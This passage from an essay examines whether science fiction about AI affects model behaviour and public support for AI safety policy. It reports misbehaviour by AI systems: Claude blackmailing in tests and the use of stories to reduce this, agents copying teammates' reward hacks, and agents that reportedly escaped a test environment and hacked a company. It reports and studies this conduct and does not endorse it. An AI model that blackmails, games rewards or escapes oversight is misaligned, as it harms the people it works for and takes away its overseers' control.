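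In a larger experiment, the researchers added about 12,000 stories to a collection of documents about the constitution. Many of the stories were about everyday situations, such as a difficult conversation, and they described what the AI character thought and felt. Adding them cut misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3 compared with the documents alone. The best mixture of documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, which is a large improvement but still a worrying rate.

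Stories may work because a narrator can give a character's reasons. When the researchers trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations like those in the tests, misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 percent. It fell to about 3 percent when the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasoning.

None of this proves that science fiction caused the blackmail, because a remedy can work without reversing the cause. Chats in which Claude advised people on their own ethical dilemmas, with no fiction involved, also reduced misbehaviour in the tests to about zero. In the basic story experiment, the comparison model read no extra stories, so kind stories about humans might have worked just as well. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't know which features of the stories matter.

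To find out whether stories about bad AI do harm, researchers would need to add such stories to a model's training data, or remove them, and keep everything else the same. Research on other kinds of bad material makes harm plausible. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports that contaminating 1 to 5 percent of the training data was enough to make models dishonest in other areas. InternetUA mentions research by Anthropic in which models that had learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. But both kinds of training are more like practicing dishonesty than reading a novel about it.

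Models can also pick up bad behaviour from what they read while working. Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models, reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94 percent cheated if the record showed that the teammate's cheat had been accepted. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again on a new task with an empty record, compared with 32 percent of those that had not.

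A user's suspicions might affect a model in a similar way. Scientific American reported that in the MIT experiment on beliefs about a chatbot's motives, people who expected manipulation set off a hostile loop in which the chatbot behaved as they expected. A chatbot continues the conversation it is given, and a wary user's messages may read like the start of a story about a sinister machine.

Vaid found that most agents copied a cheat even when its label said that it had been rejected. This is some reason to doubt that a model would learn from the defeat of science fiction villains, most of whom lose in the end. The comparison is limited, though, because a cheat is a ready-made way to finish a task, and *The Terminator* contains nothing as useful to a model.

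## Do these expectations change support for AI safety policy?

AI safety policy means laws and public measures intended to limit harm from AI, such as bans, testing requirements and limits on development. Most Americans now support some of these measures. In experiments, frightening labels and pictures of film villains have not changed average opinion, but pictures may strengthen a written warning, and reminders of films may affect people who have seen a lot of science fiction. Films have also caught the attention of two US presidents, but influenced policy less than anecdotes suggest.

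### "Killer robots"

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. In 2013 a coalition launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots to push for an international ban on these weapons. Critics called the name a scare tactic. The political scientist Charli Carpenter pointed out that this criticism makes sense only if the name scares people, and tested whether it does in a YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans.

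Carpenter described the results on Duck of Minerva, a blog about international politics. Half the respondents answered a question about weapons in dry military language, and the other half answered one about "lethal robots". A second question described a campaign for a ban as opposing either autonomous weapons or "killer robots". The wording made almost no difference. Most people opposed such weapons, nearly 40 percent of all respondents strongly, and most supported the campaign under either name. With 500 people in each group, a difference of less than about six percentage points could be due to chance, so the name may have had a small effect, but it cannot explain why most people opposed the weapons.

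Carpenter and a colleague, Kevin Young, then asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular science fiction films and series they had seen, including several with killer robots. Half answered before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so they had just been thinking about the films, and the other half answered afterwards. Carpenter and Young summarised their findings on Good Authority, a site where political scientists explain their research.

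Neither the label nor the reminder changed opinion overall. However, people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons. Their opposition was stronger when the film questions came first, but only among the keenest viewers.

The researchers did not assign people to watch films, so people who already dislike armed robots may enjoy stories in which such robots are the enemy. They did vary the order of the questions, so the effect of the reminder is better evidence of a cause. It also makes sense that a reminder works best on people who have more films to remember. But looking at smaller groups after finding no effect overall makes a chance finding more likely, so the result needs repeating. Young and Carpenter may also have reanalysed Carpenter's earlier survey, in which case the two findings about the label count as one.

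The keen viewers' opposition to armed robots fits poorly with the idea that science fiction turns people against AI in general. Someone can look forward to having a household robot and still oppose armed ones. In the panel study by Brewer and colleagues, viewing alone did not predict any change in support for AI.

Carpenter (2013), in *Beyond Robopocalypticism*, also doubted that films were the main source of the concern, because fictional robots with weapons are so varied. Some rebel, while others protect people or struggle with the ethics of killing. Carpenter suspected that people pick out the uprising stories because they are already uneasy about machines that kill. If so, the worry leads people to mention *The Terminator* rather than coming from the film.

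Opinion on these weapons does change when people learn more about the circumstances. The political scientist Michael Horowitz found that support rose when a survey presented the weapons as more necessary. He defended this approach on Duck of Minerva (2016) as a way to study how political arguments affect the public. Carpenter objected in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) that all of Horowitz's scenarios favoured the weapons, and wrote that he would have protested if a survey had described the weapons turning on their masters.

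That hypothetical survey would be closer to a film than any test of the words "killer robots" is. Over two hours, a film shows viewers details such as who built the machine, what went wrong and who died. The experiments on labels and reminders may therefore underestimate the effect of a whole film.

### Pictures of Skynet

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) tested pictures from films on 1,936 US adults in March 2020, the same people who took part in the first round of the panel study. Everyone read a definition of AI. Some also read that AI could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems, others read that it brings many dangers and could spell the end of humanity, and a further group read both statements. The researchers also randomly assigned each person to see no picture, virtual assistants (an Amazon Echo and the Siri logo), two friendly-looking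 real robots, or film villains (a Terminator with the Skynet logo, and Ultron from the *Avengers* films).

Participants then answered the panel study's questions about developing, funding and banning AI, which give a support score from 0 to 4.

| What people read | Average support for AI |
|---|---|
| Hopeful statement | 2.59 |
| Both statements | 2.55 |
| No statement | 2.50 |
| Warning | 2.41 |

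People who read the hopeful statement expressed reliably more support than those who read the warning, but by only 0.18 points. Neither group differed reliably from people who had read no statement. The pictures made no reliable difference on average, so seeing a Terminator did not by itself lead people to favor banning AI.

The pictures did affect support in combination with the text. Support was highest, at 2.70, among people who saw the virtual assistants with the hopeful statement, and lowest, at 2.22, among those who saw the film villains with the warning. This is compatible with the lack of an average effect, because a picture of Skynet could lower support beside a warning but have no effect, or the opposite effect, beside other text, leaving the average close to zero. Bingaman and colleagues suggest that people weren't sure what to make of the pictures until a matching text gave them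 a meaning.

Chance could produce part of that gap. With 16 combinations of text and picture and about 120 people in each, random variation alone would typically put about 0.3 points between the highest and lowest averages. The actual gap was 0.48 points, and the combined effect of text and picture was statistically significant (p = 0.01). But the highest and lowest groups differed in both text and picture, so the gap doesn't show how much the villains contributed. At most, putting a picture of the Terminator beside a warning makes the warning somewhat more effective.

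The definition of AI may also have weakened the effect of the pictures. Everyone read it, including people who saw no picture, and it mentioned "computers being able to think for themselves", which is already close to the plot of a film.

### Does it help to call a machine clever?

Critics of humanlike language worry that words such as "thinks" and "decides" influence people much as films do. People who come to see AI as an independent being might blame it, rather than the company, for harm, or fear losing control of it. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested these concerns between January and May of that year in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*

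Researchers gave 718 Americans seven or eight pages of articles about either language models or recommendation systems, the programs that suggest what to watch or buy. Half the versions used humanlike language. For example, one version described how nobody fully understands how the models "think", while the plainer version referred to the mechanisms behind them. Before and after reading, participants ranked who was responsible when AI caused harm. They also said whether humans might lose control of AI, how far safety testing could prevent harm, and what they thought about work and AI's effect on society.

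Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another. Unlike ordinary significance tests, Bayes factors can provide evidence that there is little or no effect. For the two technologies combined, the evidence favoured little or no effect of humanlike language on 12 of the 13 measures, including responsibility, loss of control and safety testing. It was inconclusive on the other measure, whether AI would match human teachers. For language models alone, the evidence on loss of control was also inconclusive.

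Another 97 people read articles about AI catastrophe, one of which compared AI's power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards they had a less favourable view of AI's effect on society. The question about society was the same before and after the reading, and the data were about 147,000 times more likely if opinions had changed than if they had not. The readers also had less confidence in safety testing, but this result is less secure because the questions about testing were different after the reading. Everyone answered the two sets in the same order, so people may have answered the second set more sceptically whatever they had read.

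So a few pages of argument changed people's minds, but humanlike wording didn't. This fits the results on killer robots, where describing the circumstances had an effect and the label didn't. Even the catastrophe articles had no clear effect on whether people expected humans to lose control of AI, the fear most closely associated with films.

None of these measures assessed support for a policy, and it is hard to predict how changes in them would affect that support. Someone who loses confidence in safety testing might want stricter tests, or might decide that tests are useless and demand a ban. Hou and colleagues also acknowledge that one reading session can't show what years of humanlike language would do.

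### Dystopias and drastic action

Fiction might affect which political methods people find acceptable more than which policies they want. In three experiments reported in *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018), Calvert Jones and Celia Paris found that people exposed to dystopian fiction were more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. The stories did not reduce people's trust in politics or their belief that they could influence it, contrary to what critics of the genre often assume.

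These experiments were not about AI, and a dystopia with a human tyrant has a different message from one run by machines. Viewers may learn from *The Hunger Games* that a corrupt government deserves a rebellion, but the heroes of *The Matrix* are rebels too. If the effect carries over, films about AI might make viewers more sympathetic to sabotaging a data centre without making them more supportive of a testing law. Future experiments should therefore measure support for both sabotage and laws, since measuring only support for laws would miss this effect.

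### Campaigners, headlines and presidents

Films can also influence policy through the relatively few people who campaign, write headlines or govern. For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), Carpenter interviewed leading campaigners on autonomous weapons and observed important campaign events. In a discussion on Duck of Minerva, Carpenter said that, judging by conversations with campaigners, the "killer robot" label had always been more about getting the media's attention than about frightening the public, and it seems to have got that attention.

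News coverage of a UN meeting on autonomous weapons in May 2014 drew on science fiction films. Good Authority's *The Skynet Factor* describes a Wall Street Journal headline about "Judgment Day", accompanied by a still from *RoboCop*, and a Reuters report illustrated with *The Terminator*. Campaigners made such comparisons too, publishing a piece called "Robocop Hits the Right Messages" on their website that year. Films may therefore have helped put the issue in the news, even if they did not determine what readers thought of it.

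ICDS (2018), an Estonian defence think tank, quotes Paul Scharre, who wrote a book on autonomous weapons and was struck by how much the *Terminator* films affected the debate about them. He wondered whether people would fear such weapons at all if James Cameron had never made the films. The surveys suggest that most would, since opponents mostly gave moral and practical reasons. But Scharre may still be right about the debate among experts, whom the surveys did not cover.

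The best-known case of a film influencing a president is Ronald Reagan's viewing of *WarGames*. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan's book *Dark Territory* (2016), Reagan saw it at Camp David in June 1983. A few days later, he described the plot to a group of officials and members of Congress and asked General John Vessey, the country's most senior military officer, whether someone could really break into the military's computers. Vessey reported a week later that the problem was much worse than Reagan thought. In September 1984, Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers.

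This is fairly good evidence that the film started an inquiry, because it prompted a specific question from Reagan and the directive dealt with the same subject. The film didn't supply the answer, because officials found a real weakness. Willis Ware, a computer scientist whom the screenwriters had consulted, had warned about it since the 1960s. Reagan's question was also about intruders, not about a computer with plans of its own. The most influential AI film in American politics may therefore be one whose computer is confused and has no wish to harm anyone.

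Joe Biden's case is weaker evidence. On 30 October 2023, Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful AI models to share safety test results with the government. The Associated Press reported that day that Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. In the film, a rogue AI called the Entity tricks a submarine's crew into sinking their own vessel. Bruce Reed, an aide who watched it with Biden, said the film had given Biden more to worry about if he wasn't worried already.

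But Biden had other reasons for concern. According to the same report, he had seen AI-generated fake images of himself and learned how software can clone a voice. The White House had also been working on AI safety for months, and it obtained voluntary commitments from AI companies in July, the month the film reached cinemas. The film may have made the issue more vivid to Biden, but the record doesn't show that it changed the order. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

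Such stories spread because they are surprising. Nobody has counted the films that presidents watched without acting on them, so we can't infer from two examples how often films influence policy.

### What Americans want now

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC Center poll of 2,140 US adults, conducted from 24 to 28 September 2026. Sixty-four percent thought AI was developing too fast and 8 percent too slowly. Majorities of both Democrats (76 percent) and Republicans (54 percent) said it was too fast. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Nearly as many said the same about protecting workers, compared with about half for promoting innovation.

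Fear of extinction is also widespread. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026), 38 percent of Americans were very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and another 35 percent were somewhat concerned. Eighty-six percent wanted to require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development.

Another question in the same poll suggests that these answers don't show the influence of Skynet. When Quinnipiac asked respondents which worried them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Even if all of the 33 percent supported safety standards, at least 53 percent of Americans must support them without being mainly worried about autonomous AI. Most of the support would probably remain if nobody believed that machines could rebel.

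A Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults, also from September, found that about two thirds saw at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reports that 17 percent thought this almost certain and 22 percent saw a very small risk or none. The headline goes too far, since people can see a moderate chance of disaster without being terrified. Seventy percent of Kamala Harris voters and 60 percent of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk. The groups differed more on policy, with 58 percent of Harris voters and 44 percent of Trump voters supporting a pause in development.

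Support for stopping AI development depends heavily on how the question is asked. The Future of Life Institute (2025) reports that just under two thirds of respondents to the 2025 Bryson Gillette survey, which it commissioned, supported an immediate pause until developers could prove that AI was safe. Quinnipiac offered four options, including slowing down, and found much less support for stopping.

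| Poll | What people could support | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | An immediate pause until safety is proven | Just under two thirds |
| Politico, September 2026 | A pause, because AI is now advanced enough to need one | 48% |
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | A stop until safety can be evaluated | 30% |
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | Slowing down | 47% |

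The fall from nearly two thirds to 30 percent probably reflects the different questions rather than Americans becoming more relaxed about AI within a year. Many people who accept a pause when it is the main proposal probably prefer a slowdown when that is an option. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, although most worried that AI would act on its own to harm people. Differences between questions can therefore have a far larger effect on answers than any that film pictures had in the experiments.

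People can also expect a catastrophe without making it a political priority. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026. In the poll, 27 percent thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. Twenty-five percent of all voters expected extinction but did not rank AI that highly, which leaves only about 2 percent who expected extinction and did. They make up roughly 7 percent of those who expected extinction, so voters who expected it were hardly more likely than everyone else to name AI as a top issue.

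This response is surprising from voters who expect the human race to end. Some may think the end is far off, or that politicians can't prevent it. Others may treat the belief like a familiar film plot that has little to do with how they vote. The poll can't distinguish between these explanations, but it shows that spreading a frightening belief is not enough to produce political pressure.

### Can old films explain new worries?

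Opinion of AI has changed considerably since 2021, when *The Terminator* was already 37 years old. In June 2026, 52 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37 percent in 2021 (Pew Research Center, 2026). Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55 percent of Americans in Quinnipiac's March poll expected AI to do more harm than good in their own daily lives, up 11 points in less than a year.

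Old films can't by themselves explain a change, but they could have contributed in combination with something new. If a picture of Skynet makes a warning more effective, as the experiment by Bingaman and colleagues suggests, then decades of stories about Skynet might do the same for warnings from real companies. *The AI apocalypse feels closer than ever... Hollywood saw it coming*, an NPR film discussion (Rivers, Nadworny and colleagues, 2026), similarly describes old films about killer AI as feeling more real than ever.

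Many new warnings about AI appeared in September 2026. Landymore describes an Anthropic researcher who resigned and accused the company of gambling with people's lives. He also describes an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, that called on leading companies to slow down together, an idea the heads of rival companies endorsed. Only 26 percent of people in the Politico poll thought that AI leaders' warnings about extinction were a marketing stunt. Landymore concludes that the public believes the leaders, but people can reject the marketing explanation and still distrust the leaders. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74 percent had little or no trust in AI company leaders.

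It is not clear that those warnings made people more worried, either. In September, 53 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. Opinion on the pace of development was also fairly steady. The share saying AI was advancing too quickly was 63 percent in February (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026), 71 percent in early May (YouGov, 2026) and 64 percent in September (AP-NORC). The polls differ in method and wording, so they don't rule out a modest change, but much of the rise in concern happened before the September warnings.

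Researchers would have to follow the same people over time and record which films they know to find out whether old films prepared people for new warnings. If they did, concern should have risen most among people who know the films best, but none of these polls measured that. In the 2020 panel study, people who followed technology news closely became more favourable to AI, but most of the coverage then presented AI as progress, so following the news might have a different effect now.

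### Do doomsday stories distract people from present harms?

Some critics of AI companies argue that talk of a machine apocalypse distracts from the damage AI already does. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) cites Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, who said in November 2025 that "AI is already killing us today" through unemployment, surveillance, disinformation and concentrated power. Films could add to this distraction, since a killer robot is easier to show on screen than an unfair loan decision.

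*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, reports three experiments with 10,800 people in total. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or stressed its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe, but not less concerned about immediate harms. People were already much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

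This is strong evidence against the simple version of the argument, that people have a fixed amount of worry and each new fear uses up some of it. The AP-NORC poll is consistent with this finding, since large majorities wanted the government both to keep AI under human control and to protect workers. But the study's participants saw headlines, not films or pictures of robots. A story as absorbing as *The Matrix* could have a different effect, though there is no particular reason to expect one.

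Governments and newspapers might be distracted even if individuals are not. A minister has limited time, and a research fund can't spend the same money on studying both extinction and discrimination. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about Hoes and Gilardi's result, and cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible. It also suggests that humanlike language might contribute by making speculative minds easy to imagine, but says that nobody has established this.

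*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out several steps at which the argument about institutions needs evidence. In one version, talk of extinction increases hype and investment. Supporters of this version have to show that investment rose, that the talk caused the rise, and that the investment diverted attention from present harms. ChatGPT's success is a simpler possible explanation, because it could have both attracted investors and made people worry about more powerful systems. Companies also have reasons to address present harms, such as avoiding the damage a scandal would do to their brands.

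A limit on development could also address several harms at once. The safety standards that 86 percent of Americans support might require a company to test whether its model discriminates and whether it resists being shut down. The two concerns compete most when they need different experts or separate budgets, and an opinion poll can't measure how often that happens.

### "That sounds like science fiction"

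Films could also weaken support for safety policy by making a real danger sound silly. In a Duck of Minerva discussion of Carpenter's survey, one reader worried that the name "killer robots" would undermine a serious cause because opponents could belittle it by bringing up *The Terminator*. Carpenter had designed the survey with the idea that the name might increase opposition to the weapons by frightening people or reduce it by sounding ridiculous. The name had no noticeable effect in either direction.

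The experiment with film pictures also gives no sign of ridicule. People who saw Skynet and Ultron beside the warning supported AI least, whereas they should have been relatively relaxed about it if the pictures had made the warning laughable. Ridicule could still matter among officials and editors, who have more influence than the average respondent and may be more afraid of looking foolish.

Some influential people have dismissed the larger risks. An editorial in the journal *Nature*, headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", called fearmongering about existential risk unconstructive. In response, *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that people can care about both short-term and long-term risks, and that critics overlook how risk management works. People insure their homes even though a fire is unlikely, because the loss would be so great. By the same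 reasoning, showing that an AI catastrophe is improbable would not be enough to dismiss it.

*Humanity in the Age of AI* goes further, calling the 2025 discussion of existential risk speculative ideology. Its argument relies partly on the claim that there was no evidence of strategic misalignment, in which AI systems deliberately pursue goals against their makers' wishes. That claim was debatable even then, because Anthropic had reported its blackmail tests in May 2025. It became harder to defend after OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and hacked another company in July 2026.

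The comparison with science fiction is a reasonable warning that films like *The Terminator* are not good evidence of danger. Screenwriters choose plots for drama, so a danger's appearance in many films makes it neither more nor less likely. The military's computers would have been just as insecure if General Vessey had dismissed Reagan's question about them as the plot of a teenage thriller.

Some real incidents involving language models may sound like science fiction because the models learned from it. The Anthropic researchers suggested that Claude's blackmail was partly a continuation of familiar stories about AI. If so, dismissing a report because it sounds like science fiction would mean ignoring a clue about what went wrong.
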